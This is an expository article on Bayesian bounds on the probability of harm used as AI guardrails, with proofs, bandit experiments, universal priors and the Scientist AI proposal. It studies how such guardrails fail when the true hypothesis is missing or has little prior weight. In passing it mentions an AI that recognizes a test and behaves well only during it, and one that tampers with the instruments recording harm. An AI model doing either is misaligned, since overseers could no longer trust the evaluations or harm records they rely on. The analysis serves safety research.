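# Bayesian safety bounds when the true hypothesis is missing or has too little prior weight

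## What do Bayesian harm bounds promise, and where do they assume the truth is known to the system?

A Bayesian harm bound is an upper limit on the probability that a proposed action will cause harm. An AI system computes it by considering many possible explanations of its data, weighting each by how well it fits, and looking for credible ones under which the action is likely to cause harm. The bound is meant for use in a guardrail, which checks each action an AI system proposes and rejects it if the estimated probability of harm is above a fixed limit.

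Testing an AI system beforehand covers only a sample of situations, which is the case for also checking every action. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio points out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that a test can reveal a danger, but passing it proves little. The system may be used under conditions that differ from the test, attackers may try something the testers never thought of, and the system may recognize the test and behave well only while it lasts.

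The main theorems come from *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), published in the 2025 proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. The theorems show that, under certain conditions, the system's bound lies above the true probability of harm. The most important condition is that the explanations the system considers must already include one that describes the world exactly.

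### Theories, posteriors and harm

A theory, or hypothesis, assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations and a probability of harm to every action the system might propose. For a robot that can see the full state of its surroundings, a theory gives the probability of each next state after each action. The harm probability of an action is the total probability of the next states that count as harmful. Bengio and colleagues treat harm as a yes-or-no event and leave its definition open. They also leave to later work the task of building a process that supplies the system with information about harm.

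The hypothesis class is the set of theories to which the system can assign probability. Before any data arrive, each theory has a prior weight, and the weights add up to one. Once the system has seen data D, Bayes' rule gives a theory τ the posterior

P(τ | D) = P(τ) · P(D | τ) / Σ P(τ′) · P(D | τ′)

where P(D | τ), the likelihood, is the probability of the data under τ, and the sum runs over the whole class. A theory gains weight when it gave the data more probability than the class did on average. A theory that starts at zero stays at zero, because the rule only ever multiplies.

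T is the true theory, the process that generates the observations and the harm. Realizability is the assumption that T is in the class of theories and has positive prior weight. Misspecification means that T is not in the class.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a theory τ from the truth T measures how wrong τ is. It is the average, over observations that the true process generates, of the logarithm of P(observation | T) / P(observation | τ), and its units are nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two theories agree and positive otherwise. If a coin is fair and τ gives heads a probability of 3/4, the divergence is ½ ln(0.5/0.75) + ½ ln(0.5/0.25), or about 0.14 nats. With independent tosses, the log of the posterior ratio between T and τ rises by that amount per toss on average. Over 100 tosses, the average rise is about 14.4, which corresponds to a factor of about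 1.8 million in favour of T. Bayesian learning works because of this upward drift, but T can benefit from it only if T has some prior weight.

### A committee with one member who is right

Bengio and colleagues motivate their bounds by imagining a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. Each member states the probability that a proposed action will cause harm.

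The highest harm probability given by any committee member is never lower than the correct member's, because the correct member is on the committee. An equal-weight average can be lower, and it can fail when the correct member is in the minority. Suppose there are ten members and the limit is 10%. Nine members put the probability of harm at 1% and one puts it at 60%. The average is 6.9%, so the action goes ahead under averaging, even though the true probability of harm is 60% if the tenth member is correct.

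Theories are not equally credible, and a system that heeded every implausible one would never act. The two theorems use different methods to discount implausible theories by their posterior probability without excluding the true one. Both assume that the true theory is among those the system considers. If it is missing, the most pessimistic theory in the set may still give a high enough estimate of harm, but only by luck.

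### The bound for independent data

The easier theorem covers observations drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The system looks for the theory S that maximizes the product of a theory's posterior probability and the probability of harm under it. If the true theory T has positive prior weight and all theories in the class are distinct, then with probability one there is some number of observations N after which the harm probability under S is at least as high as under T.

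The proof is short. By a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949, the posterior converges to certainty on T, so from some point on T has more posterior weight than any other theory. After that point,

P(T | D) · harm(S) ≥ P(S | D) · harm(S) ≥ P(T | D) · harm(T).

The left inequality holds because T now has the largest posterior, and the right one holds because S maximizes the product. Dividing by P(T | D) gives harm(S) ≥ harm(T).

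The realizability assumption comes from Doob's theorem, which covers a truth drawn at random from the prior and allows exceptions with a total prior probability of zero. If the class is countable, meaning its theories can be listed one by one, a theory with positive weight cannot be an exception, but a theory with zero weight can. The theorem does not apply to a truth outside the class.

Even with realizability, the result guarantees that N exists but gives no way to tell whether N has passed. Before then, S can underestimate the danger. Bengio and colleagues note that convergence rates are available under further assumptions about the prior and the class. They also concede that independent data are unrealistic. An agent's data are clearly not independent, since its own actions change what it sees next.

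### The bound for sequential data

The more general theorem drops the independence assumption, so each observation may depend on the entire past, including the system's own actions. The system ranks its theories by posterior weight and forms a plausible set. A theory belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. With posterior weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02 and α = 0.1, the set contains the first two theories. The third is excluded because 0.08 is less than a tenth of 0.98. Since the combined weight never exceeds one, every theory with a posterior weight of at least α is included. For α strictly between 0 and 1, the set is finite even when the class of theories is infinite.

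The harm bound is the highest harm probability that any theory in the plausible set gives. Pick a tolerated failure probability δ. If

α < δ · P(T),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound is at or above the true harm probability at every time step, for every action in every situation.

The "every" matters here. A system that proposes a million actions does not get a million chances for the bound to fail. One event, T staying in the plausible set forever, covers all the actions at once. (This is the theorem for exact posteriors. A neural network that approximates them brings errors of its own, which Bengio and colleagues list among their open problems.)

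If T has a prior weight of one in a thousand and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.00005. Bengio and colleagues also prove a cruder bound that doesn't use the plausible set. It divides the largest product of posterior and harm probability by δ · P(T). With the same numbers, this multiplies the product by 20,000, which will often push the bound above 1, where it is useless as a limit on a probability. The plausible-set version is therefore the better one to try in practice, as the paper does in a small simulated bandit problem.

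### The step in the proof that needs the truth

The proof for sequential data follows a single quantity, the inverse of the true theory's posterior:

Wₜ = 1 / P(T | the first t observations).

If T starts with a weight of one in a thousand, W starts at 1,000. The danger is that W grows very large, because then T drops out of the plausible set. When a new observation z arrives, Bayes' rule changes W by a simple factor:

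Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ · m(z) / p(z).

Here p(z) is the probability of the observation z under T, and m(z) is the posterior-weighted average of its probabilities under all the theories in the class. W increases when p(z) is less than m(z).

How does W change in expectation? Each possible z counts in proportion to how often the world actually produces it. Call that probability q(z). The expected factor is

Σ q(z) · m(z) / p(z).

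This is where the proof uses realizability. The data come from T, so q(z) equals p(z), and the two cancel. That leaves the sum of m(z), which is at most 1 because m is a probability distribution. So W does not rise in expectation, which makes it a supermartingale.

The rest of the argument uses a standard inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds* (2025) explains that a supermartingale that is bounded below reaches a large threshold only with small probability. If the supermartingale is never negative, the chance of it ever reaching λ is at most its starting value divided by λ. Setting λ to W₀/δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, W never reaches λ, so the posterior of T never falls below δ times its prior weight. Since α is smaller than this product, T then always stays in the plausible set, and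 the maximum harm probability over the set is at least T's.

Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a stock that never rises in expectation. If such a stock had a better than 1-in-20 chance of going up twentyfold, an investor could buy it, wait, and make money on average, so its price would rise in expectation after all. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) presents Ville's inequality as a limit on the winnings of a gambler who bets against a probability model. The limit holds when that model generates the outcomes, but a gambler betting against a model that doesn't generate them faces no such limit. In the harm bound, the rest of the class is in effect betting against T.

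Suppose the class contains two theories of a coin, heads with probability ¾ and heads with probability ¼, at equal prior weight. For the ¾ theory, W starts at 2. Heads raises the theory's posterior to ¾ and lowers W to 4/3, while tails cuts the posterior to ¼ and raises W to 4. If the ¾ theory is true, the expected W after one toss is ¾ · 4/3 + ¼ · 4 = 2, the same as before the toss. If the coin is instead fair, so that neither theory is true, the expected W is ½ · 4/3 + ½ · 4 = 8/3, an increase of a third. The same holds for the ¼ theory by symmetry, so neither theory has the protection that Ville's inequality gave to T.

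*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) uses the same cancellation in hypothesis testing to show that the posterior odds against a null hypothesis do not rise in expectation when the null hypothesis is true. Assuming the null hypothesis is true is harmless there, because the guarantee is supposed to fail when it is false, which is how the test detects the falsehood. A guardrail, however, has to work whichever hypothesis is true.

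A better proof could not, in general, guarantee a higher posterior for T. Bengio and colleagues construct a class of two theories that differ only on the first observation, to which T assigns probability δ and the other theory assigns probability 1. That observation still occurs with probability δ. When it does, and T's prior weight is small, T's posterior falls to roughly δ times that weight and stays there, because the theories agree on all later observations.

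T also has to be right about harm, which is a stricter requirement than being right about the observations. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that agree on all the data for as long as the instruments work. Under one, the harm variable means that harm has occurred. Under the other, it means that the instruments have recorded harm. Data from working instruments can't separate the two, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. The sequential bound still works well here if both theories are in the class. For small enough α, both are very likely to stay in the plausible set until the first recording failure, and the maximum over that set takes account of whichever gives the higher harm probability, so the system can avoid tampering with the instruments. If the class held only the theory about records, that theory could fit every observation perfectly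 and the guardrail would still miss any harm the instruments didn't record.

### Earlier cautious agents rest on the same assumption

Two earlier results by overlapping groups of researchers use the same device, a worst case over a set of theories with high posterior weight.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized reinforcement learner, an agent that chooses actions to collect reward. The agent selects world-models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until together they cover a fraction β of its posterior. It then follows the policy whose worst expected reward across those models is highest. When a mentor, such as a trusted human, seems likely to do much better than that worst case, the agent lets the mentor choose the action.

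The safety theorem covers events that have never happened before, including catastrophes that nobody has defined in advance. If an event is not too hard to compute, the agent avoids causing its first occurrence with probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/(c·w), where w is the prior weight of the true world-model and c is a constant that depends on the event. The proof uses a modified copy of the true model that is identical until the event happens and gives zero reward forever after. Until then, the two models predict the same data, so the copy's posterior stays at c times the true model's. By the cancellation above, the true model's posterior is unlikely to fall far. The copy therefore stays in the worst-case set if β is close enough to 1, and in the worst case causing the event is worth nothing to the agent.

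So for this theorem to hold, the class must contain both the true world and its doctored copy. Cohen and Hutter assume it contains the true world. It also contains the copy because they include every model within some limit on computing time and memory.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) applies the idea to imitation. Its system holds a posterior over models of a human demonstrator and uses a threshold α to form a set of plausible models, a construction later reused for the harm bound. The system takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to the demonstrator taking it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks the demonstrator to act. If the true model of the demonstrator is in the set, the system is never more likely to take an action itself than the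 demonstrator would be. The true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight.

They illustrate this with a toy travel agency, where the imitator learns to send restaurant requests on behalf of three clients who quit if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator's model class contains about half a million demonstrator models. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client ever quit. However, the simulated demonstrator had exactly the form of one of the models in the class, so the test shows how the method behaves when its assumption holds.

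Cohen and colleagues name realizability, their paper's Assumption 1, as a main weakness, along with the choice of α. They write that "realistically, in many contexts, the realizability assumption is infeasible." They recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the true model's prior weight, but they have no general advice on how a designer can estimate that weight without knowing the true model.

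Less technical accounts can obscure the assumption that the true hypothesis is among those the system considers. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio proposes a hypothesis class of computer programs, with more prior weight for shorter ones. He argues that an action is safe if no plausible hypothesis predicts major harm, because the correct hypothesis, as the best possible account of the data, must be among the plausible ones. But he allows in the same passage that this hypothesis might only be the best one a human could conceive. That theory might put the probability of harm at 1% when the true probability is 50%, so an action could be harmful even if no plausible theory predicts harm. The more recent *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explicitly states its safety result relative to the Bayesian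 posterior, not the ground truth.

### Little weight, no weight, or no such theory

The condition α < δ · P(T) can fail for three reasons, and they call for different remedies.

The true theory may be in the class but have very little prior weight. The theorem still holds, but only if α is also tiny, which lets more theories into the plausible set, and any of them can block an action. Nobody knows P(T), the true theory's prior weight. A designer who guesses too high will set α too large and lose the guarantee without any warning.

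The true theory may instead have a prior weight of zero, even though the designer listed it. No positive α then satisfies the condition. Bengio and colleagues give an example with three theories of a coin, one fair and two biased equally in opposite directions. The coin is fair, but the prior splits all its weight between the two biased theories. The log of the ratio between their posteriors is then a random walk with no drift, so the posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one bias and near-certainty in the other.

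Zero weight is less unusual than that example suggests. Any prior that spreads smoothly over a continuum, such as every possible bias of a coin between 0 and 1, gives each single value a weight of zero. In well-behaved models of this sort, the posterior still concentrates near the truth, and theories very near T can serve in its place. The two proofs above do not cover this case, because they track the weight of one particular theory. But the designer can address it without thinking of a new theory, either by changing the prior or by proving a result about neighbourhoods of T.

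If the class does not contain the true theory, changing the prior weights cannot add it. The q(z) in the proof then belongs to a process that matches none of the theories, so the cancellation does not work for any of them. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues remark that their convergence result has a natural substitute, in which the posterior concentrates on the theories in the class with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. The argument for the harm bound then holds with one of these closest theories in place of T, but it bounds only the probability of harm under that theory. The proof does not relate this probability to the probability of harm in the world.

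## What if the true theory is in the class but has very little prior weight?

The bound for sequential data weakens as the prior weight of the true theory T shrinks. The theorem holds for every tolerated failure probability δ above α/P(T), so the probability that T ever leaves the plausible set is at most α/P(T). If α is 0.0001 and T has a prior weight of 0.01, this limit is 1%. With a weight of 0.001 it is 10%, and with a weight of 0.0001 it is 100%, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

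The two-theory example from Bengio and colleagues, in which the rival theory assigns the first observation a probability of 1, shows that this loss can occur. With α still at 0.0001, suppose T has a prior weight of 0.001 and assigns that observation a probability of 9.9%. If the observation occurs, T's posterior falls to about 0.000099, just under α, and stays there. T therefore drops out permanently 9.9% of the time, against a limit of 10%. If T instead has a prior weight of 0.0001 and assigns the observation a probability of 99%, its posterior falls to the same value, but in 99% of cases. Whenever T drops out and the rival gives a lower estimate of some action's harm than T does, the harm bound fails for that action.

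A designer who guesses P(T) ten times too high multiplies the permitted failure probability by ten, while a guess ten times too low only makes the guardrail more cautious than necessary. The data do not reveal the mistake, because the theories that remain after T drops out are the ones that fit the data well. (In their 2026 paper Bengio and colleagues use the letter α for something else, the rise in the log-odds of harm at which a guardrail withholds a prediction.)

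### The bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated ten-armed bandit, a standard test problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of ten options, called arms, and receives a reward. The rewards depend on a hidden vector of ten zeros and ones, and each of the 1,024 possible vectors is one theory. An episode lasts up to 25 steps, and a harmful outcome kills the agent. At every step, the guardrail forbids each arm whose estimated harm probability exceeds a limit C. If it forbids all ten, the episode ends. They compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, for several values of C.

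| Guardrail | Harm estimate | Deaths and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Independent-data rule | Harm probability under the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm | About as cautious as the plausible-set rule with small α |
| Plausible-set rule | Highest harm probability in the plausible set | Few deaths and little reward when α is near 0, frequent deaths when α is near 1 |
| Posterior average | Average harm probability over all theories, weighted by posterior | No deaths at low limits, frequent deaths at higher ones, generally less reward than the cheating rule |
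| Cheating rule | Harm probability under the true theory | Almost no deaths at low limits, many at a limit of 10% |

The cheating rule does badly at a limit of 10% because the limit applies to each action separately, which is much weaker than a limit on the whole episode. If each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of killing the agent, the agent dies in about 93% of episodes. This problem is unrelated to Bayesian inference and affects even a guardrail that uses the true theory.

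The plausible-set rule's behaviour depends almost entirely on α. When α is close to 0, the set includes so many theories that almost every arm is too dangerous under at least one of them, even when C is fairly high. As α rises, the agent takes more risks, earns more and dies more often. At C = 0.1 and high α, reward starts to fall because early deaths cut episodes short. In the middle of the range, the result is disappointing because the rule is meant to be more careful than the posterior average but behaves much like it, sometimes with less reward and more deaths, sometimes with more reward and fewer deaths.

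With a uniform prior, each vector has a weight of 1/1024, so for δ = 0.05 the theorem requires α to be below 0.05/1024, or about 0.00005. At any α above roughly 0.001, the theorem's limit on the failure probability exceeds 100%. It therefore gives no guarantee for settings in the middle of the range between 0 and 1, though these may work well.

A second test measured how often the bound was above the true harm probability. The agent picked arms at random, with no rejections or deaths. At larger values of α, the bound held far more often than the theorem guarantees, but for actions with a true harm probability of 50% it was usually too low. The high overall success rate came from the less dangerous actions, where an underestimate would matter less.

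The true vector was always among the 1,024, and the experimenters knew its prior weight exactly. So the experiment shows how the choice of α trades deaths against reward when the class contains the true theory. It does not test what happens when the true theory is missing, and it gives little guidance on choosing α when the weight is unknown.

### A theory 100 bits long

Real theories of the world do not come in a list of 1,024. A common way to spread a prior over a very large class is to write each theory in a fixed code and give a theory of L bits a weight of about 2^−L, so that each extra bit halves the weight. (For the weights to sum to at most one, no theory's code may be the beginning of another's.)

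A theory 100 bits long then has a prior weight of about 8 × 10^−31. For δ = 0.05, α must be below about 4 × 10^−32. A hundred bits is only about a dozen characters of ordinary text. A theory of 1,000 bits, the length of a longish sentence, has a weight of about 10^−301.

An α this small can let in an enormous number of theories. Before any data arrive, the plausible set contains every theory of up to 104 bits. Once data have arrived, the set's definition limits it to roughly ln(1/p)/α theories, where p is the posterior of the leading theory. If the leading theory holds half of the posterior, the limit is nearly 2 × 10^31 theories. The set may be far smaller if the data are informative, but the guarantee requires searching all of it for the highest harm probability.

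More data do not necessarily shrink the set to something harmless. Suppose the class contains all programs up to some generous length. Then for any theory, it contains a copy that agrees with the theory about everything so far but adds a prediction that the next proposed action will cause harm. If the added prediction takes c bits, the copy has about 2^−c of the original's weight. Both fit the past data equally well, so this ratio stays the same until someone takes the action. Even when T holds most of the posterior, an α of 4 × 10^−32 admits every such copy whose added prediction takes up to about 100 bits. The guardrail would therefore reject any action that can be singled out in 100 bits. Bengio and colleagues list a version of this as an open problem, noting that simple theories that fit even an arbitrarily large dataset may predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a mentor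 who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help.

The designer could instead pick a larger α and hope that the data lift T into the set later. Suppose T is the theory that a coin is fair and has 2^−100 of the prior weight, while a rival theory that puts the probability of heads at ¾ has nearly all the rest. T's log-odds against the rival rise by about 0.14 nats per toss on average, so T needs about 420 tosses to enter a plausible set with α = 0.0001. Until then, a harm that only T predicts has no effect on the guardrail. This is a favourable case, because every toss provides evidence about which theory is true. If the theories differ only in situations the system has yet to meet, T may stay outside the set indefinitely.

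Bengio summarizes the theorems as assuming "a sufficiently broad prior." But the prior weights must add up to one, so covering more theories leaves less weight for each. A designer who widens the class to make sure it includes T will therefore usually have to lower α.

### When every single theory has zero weight

When a prior spreads over a continuum and gives every theory zero weight, a designer can divide the continuum into cells and treat each cell as one theory. But the weights quickly become tiny. Ten parameters with a thousand steps each make 10^30 cells, so under a uniform prior each cell has about as much weight as the 100-bit theory. The theory that stands for a cell also only approximates the true theory inside it.

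For a continuum of theories, statisticians usually ask instead whether the posterior concentrates in ever smaller neighbourhoods of T as independent data accumulate, which they call consistency. Doob's theorem guarantees consistency under any prior for every T outside some set with prior probability zero.

The weakness of Doob's theorem is that the prior determines which theories count as negligible. A prior that puts all its weight on one theory satisfies the theorem, yet it is inconsistent at every other theory. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) discusses this objection and replies that for a well-chosen prior the theorem guarantees consistency on a very large set. This reply is good for models with a fixed, finite number of parameters, but much weaker for richer classes, such as the class of all probability distributions on the whole numbers. *On the frequentist validity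 of Bayesian limits* (2016) points out that in such classes the exceptional set, where consistency can fail, can be very large. Doob's theorem also relies on every observation having the same distribution. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) gives an example with independent but differently distributed observations in which a theorem of Doob's type fails.

In *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963), the statistician David Freedman argued that whether exceptions of prior probability zero matter depends on where the truth comes from. If nature draws the truth at random from a known law, and the prior is that law, Doob's result is completely satisfactory. If the truth is fixed but unknown, and the statistician chose the prior for convenience, it becomes important to know which truths are exceptions. The designer of a guardrail is in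 the second situation, because the true world was not a random draw from the designer's prior.

Freedman also built a counterexample, which *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) recounts. The data are positive integers, and the class contains every probability distribution on them. The truth is a geometric distribution with parameter ¼ (geometric distributions describe how many attempts it takes to get a first success). The prior gives positive weight to every open neighbourhood of this truth. Yet with probability one, the posterior converges to the geometric distribution with parameter ¾, so the system becomes more and more certain of a wrong answer.

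For distributions on the integers, inconsistency like that in the example is typical in a topological sense, because the pairs of truth and prior that give consistency form a topologically negligible set. However, Freedman found priors for this class that are consistent at every truth. One way to construct them is to break a random fraction off a stick of length one as the probability of the integer 1, then a random fraction of the remainder for the integer 2, and so on. A prior of this general kind can approximate any other prior. A designer who knows about the problem can therefore avoid it in this class.

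Bayesians tended to respond, as Diaconis and Freedman put it, "Oh, nobody would ever use a prior like that." In reply, their 1986 paper uses priors that people had proposed. The task is to estimate a quantity from measurements whose random errors have an unknown distribution. The quantity has a normal prior. The error distribution has a Dirichlet prior, a standard choice for unknown distributions, centred on the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution and adjusted so that positive and negative errors are equally likely.

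For some well-behaved error distributions, the Bayes estimate does not converge to the true value. With a large sample, it is about equally likely to be close to a value above the truth or to one the same distance below it. The errors in the counterexample are symmetric, smooth and bounded, with their highest peak at zero and a smaller peak on each side. The estimate fails because it comes to behave as if the errors were known to follow the Cauchy distribution, and for this data the Cauchy likelihood is highest at a point to one side of the truth. The mean or median of the measurements would converge to the true value.

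Lorraine Schwartz (1965), in *On Bayes Procedures*, had already found two conditions that together rule such failures out. First, the prior must give positive weight to every KL neighbourhood of the truth, which is the set of theories whose KL divergence from T is below some ε above zero. Second, there must be a statistical test that tells T apart from all the theories outside a chosen neighbourhood of T, with error rates that shrink uniformly as data accumulate. The posterior weight outside the chosen neighbourhood then goes to zero.

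Her proof compares how fast two average likelihoods shrink relative to the likelihood of T. For theories outside the neighbourhood, the average shrinks exponentially at some rate r that the test provides. For theories within ε of T, it shrinks no faster than e^(−nε) after n observations, up to an arbitrarily small correction to the rate. The proof chooses ε smaller than r. If the theories within ε of T have a combined prior weight of w, the posterior weight outside the neighbourhood is eventually at most about e^(−n(r−ε))/w, which goes to zero as n grows. A small w therefore delays convergence by about ln(1/w)/(r−ε) observations but doesn't prevent it.

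Freedman's prior fails to meet the requirement of closeness in KL divergence. A theory can give nearly the right probability to every common outcome and still have a large KL divergence, because it gives rare outcomes far too little probability. Each time one of those rare outcomes occurs, the theory loses a lot of posterior weight.

Schwartz also gives an example in which the prior alone determines whether the estimates converge to the truth. Her theories have a parameter between 0 and ½, and the truth is at 0. Each theory close to 0 assigns almost no probability to a narrow strip of outcomes that is as likely under the truth as any other strip of the same width, so the theories' KL divergence from the truth does not shrink as the parameter approaches 0. Under a uniform prior the estimates still converge to the truth. The strips for theories next to 0 are so narrow that observations are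 unlikely to fall into them for a long time, and the uniform prior gives those theories enough weight for this to keep the posterior near the truth. Under a prior whose density falls off extremely steeply near 0, the posterior moves away from the truth. Both priors give positive weight to every interval around 0, so positive weight near the truth is not always enough for consistency. The uniform case also shows that Schwartz's KL condition, though sufficient for consistency, is not necessary.

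Even consistency would not be enough for a guardrail. It concentrates the posterior on theories that predict the observations almost as T does, but those theories can replace T only if they also give nearly the same harm probabilities.

### The choice of programming language

A universal prior gives positive weight to every computable environment, and usually more weight to those with shorter programs. Program length depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. For pure prediction, this choice hardly matters in theory, because when the truth is a deterministic computable sequence, changing the machine changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant.

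The choice of universal machine can matter a great deal for an agent that acts. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that some universal machines make AIXI behave absurdly. AIXI is an idealized agent that holds a universal prior over environments and picks actions to maximize its expected future reward.

Their main example is the "dogmatic prior," which can be built for any computable policy π, however foolish. It comes from choosing a machine that gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves just like the usual universal mixture as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. This environment's share of the weight is 1/(1+ε), or about 99% for ε = 0.01. The share never changes while the agent follows π, because both parts of the mixture predict exactly the same data. Departing from π has an expected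 value below ε, so the agent follows π as long as doing so has an expected value above ε. If π predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly and earns a reward for each, AIXI will keep getting a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half.

The false environment works like the altered copy of the true model that Cohen and Hutter use to make their cautious agent avoid unprecedented events. Their threat of zero reward protects the agent from real danger, but here the threat only keeps it following π, an arbitrary policy. If a guardrail counts zero reward forever as harm, a false environment with 99% of the posterior would be in every plausible set and would block every departure from π. With ε = 0.01, the prior weights of the other theories also fall about a hundredfold, so if T is one of them and α stays the same, a failure limit of 0.1% rises to 10%.

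Leike and Hutter construct an "indifference prior" for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. They use a machine on which every program begins with m extra bits that scramble the agent's actions. Averaged over all the scramblings, the agent's actions don't affect what it expects to see, so every policy is optimal. Running an ordinary program on this machine takes m additional bits, so with m = 100, the weight of each ordinary program falls by a factor of 2^100. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a "Gödel prior" that stops a computable variant of AIXI from taking any action at all.

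Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines behind the first two priors unnatural, and no sensible designer would choose one on purpose. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring that the chosen machine and a reference machine can each imitate the other with a short program only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. Markus Müller had earlier looked for a stable ranking of machines by how easily they simulate one another, but no such ranking exists.

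More exploration can reduce the influence of a bad prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a theory at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if that theory were true. But Leike and Hutter warn that one exploring agent with a convergence guarantee has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. A guardrail is meant to block those actions, and while it blocks them, the system gets no data that could disprove a false warning.

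## Can the hypothesis class be made large enough to contain the truth?

A designer who doesn't know which theory is true can try to include every theory that a computer could run. The standard way is to run a universal Turing machine on a program made of random coin flips. The prior weight of a theory is the probability that the flips form a program for it. This is the Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. A universal mixture is the average of all computable theories, weighted by a prior of this kind. Every computable theory has positive weight, but those that need long programs have so little that α must be tiny.

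This works well for predicting observations. If a theory has prior weight w, the mixture's total log loss never exceeds that theory's by more than ln(1/w). For a 100-bit theory, that is about 69 nats, however many observations follow. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of what changes when a reasoner is part of the world it reasons about, points out that this guarantee doesn't require the world to be computable. The bound holds relative to every computable predictor, whatever process produces the data.

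A program can predict the observations almost perfectly and still give the wrong probability of harm, so accurate prediction is not enough for a guardrail. A universal class therefore guarantees the bound only if the true theory is computable and the system can use it.

### Realizability in the Scientist AI proposal

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent argument that the class can contain the truth. It describes the Scientist AI, a system under development at the organisation LawZero. Its core is the Predictor, a neural network that gives probabilities for statements in natural language, mathematics or code. The Predictor is trained to match the posterior Pₙ, which results from updating a broad prior over theories on a fixed dataset of n records. Each theory is a causal model, a program that specifies, for every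 statement, which other statements its truth depends on and how.

Requirement 3.11 of the paper, the realizability assumption, is that at least one causal model is correct, meaning that conditioning the prior on that model gives exactly the true distribution P∗. The prior gives every causal model positive weight, including any correct one.

Exact agreement with P∗ is a demanding requirement because P∗ covers the truth of every statement in the system's language and the process that selects which records enter the dataset. The language includes statements about the forecasts that the system will release, so P∗ covers those too.

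Bengio and colleagues justify the requirement by arguing that the language is general enough to allow words, mathematics and code of any length. They also cite the Church–Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure. They conclude that the class can express every known scientific model.

That is a good reason to think the class includes every theory a scientist could write down today, but a weaker reason to think it contains the truth. Newtonian mechanics, for example, is a known scientific model in the class, but it is not exactly true. The Church–Turing thesis is about procedures, so it leaves open whether the probabilities in nature are computable. If they are, a universal class contains the true theory, at least in principle.

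### What the Scientist AI safety theorem proves

Bengio and colleagues also prove a safety theorem, but it does not depend on Requirement 3.11. The theorem is about training, which produces a network that only approximates Pₙ. They want to show that the network's errors are unlikely to combine into serious harm.

They define a Predictor's residual risk as the rise in the log-odds of a harmful event over its whole deployment behind the guardrail, compared with a system that never answers. A Predictor is dangerous if this rise exceeds a chosen limit, A_safe. The theorem is

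P(training has produced a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C · R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the limit C · R is one in a million. The proof sorts Predictors into narrow bands by loss. Within each band, the dangerous share after training is at most C · R, so the average over all bands is too.

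The theorem is only useful if R and C are small, and the argument for a small R is informal. Bengio and colleagues consider a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could do severe harm only by slipping past the guardrail on 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. The authors call the 1% illustrative and note that the theorem does not assume independence. But the share is this small only because the example does assume it. If the errors have a common cause, a Predictor that makes one may well make them all.

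A posterior that lacks the true theory would be such a common cause. The theorem does not protect against it, because residual risk is a probability under Pₙ. Suppose Pₙ puts the probability of harm at 1% whether or not the system answers, but answering actually raises it from 1% to 50%. The true rise in log-odds is about 4.6, but the rise under Pₙ is zero, so a Predictor that matches Pₙ perfectly would count as safe.

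Even a perfect Predictor must meet a second condition, because the guardrail checks answers one at a time and many small risks can add up. If each of 1,000 answers adds 0.01 to the log-odds of harm, the total increase is 10, enough to turn a one-in-a-million risk into about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore add an assumption they call guardrail adequacy, which is that the perfect Predictor's residual risk under Pₙ is at most A_safe. They say someone must check this assumption for each kind of harm and each deployment. With it, they also get a simpler result that does not depend on C or R. As computing power grows and the Predictor approaches Pₙ, its residual risk approaches that of the perfect Predictor. But this result also measures risk by Pₙ.

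They write that their theorems do not settle the separate question of whether Pₙ "adequately recognizes the relevant hazards". Realizability would help to answer it, but only with enough informative data, since a posterior can miss a hazard even when the true theory is in the class.

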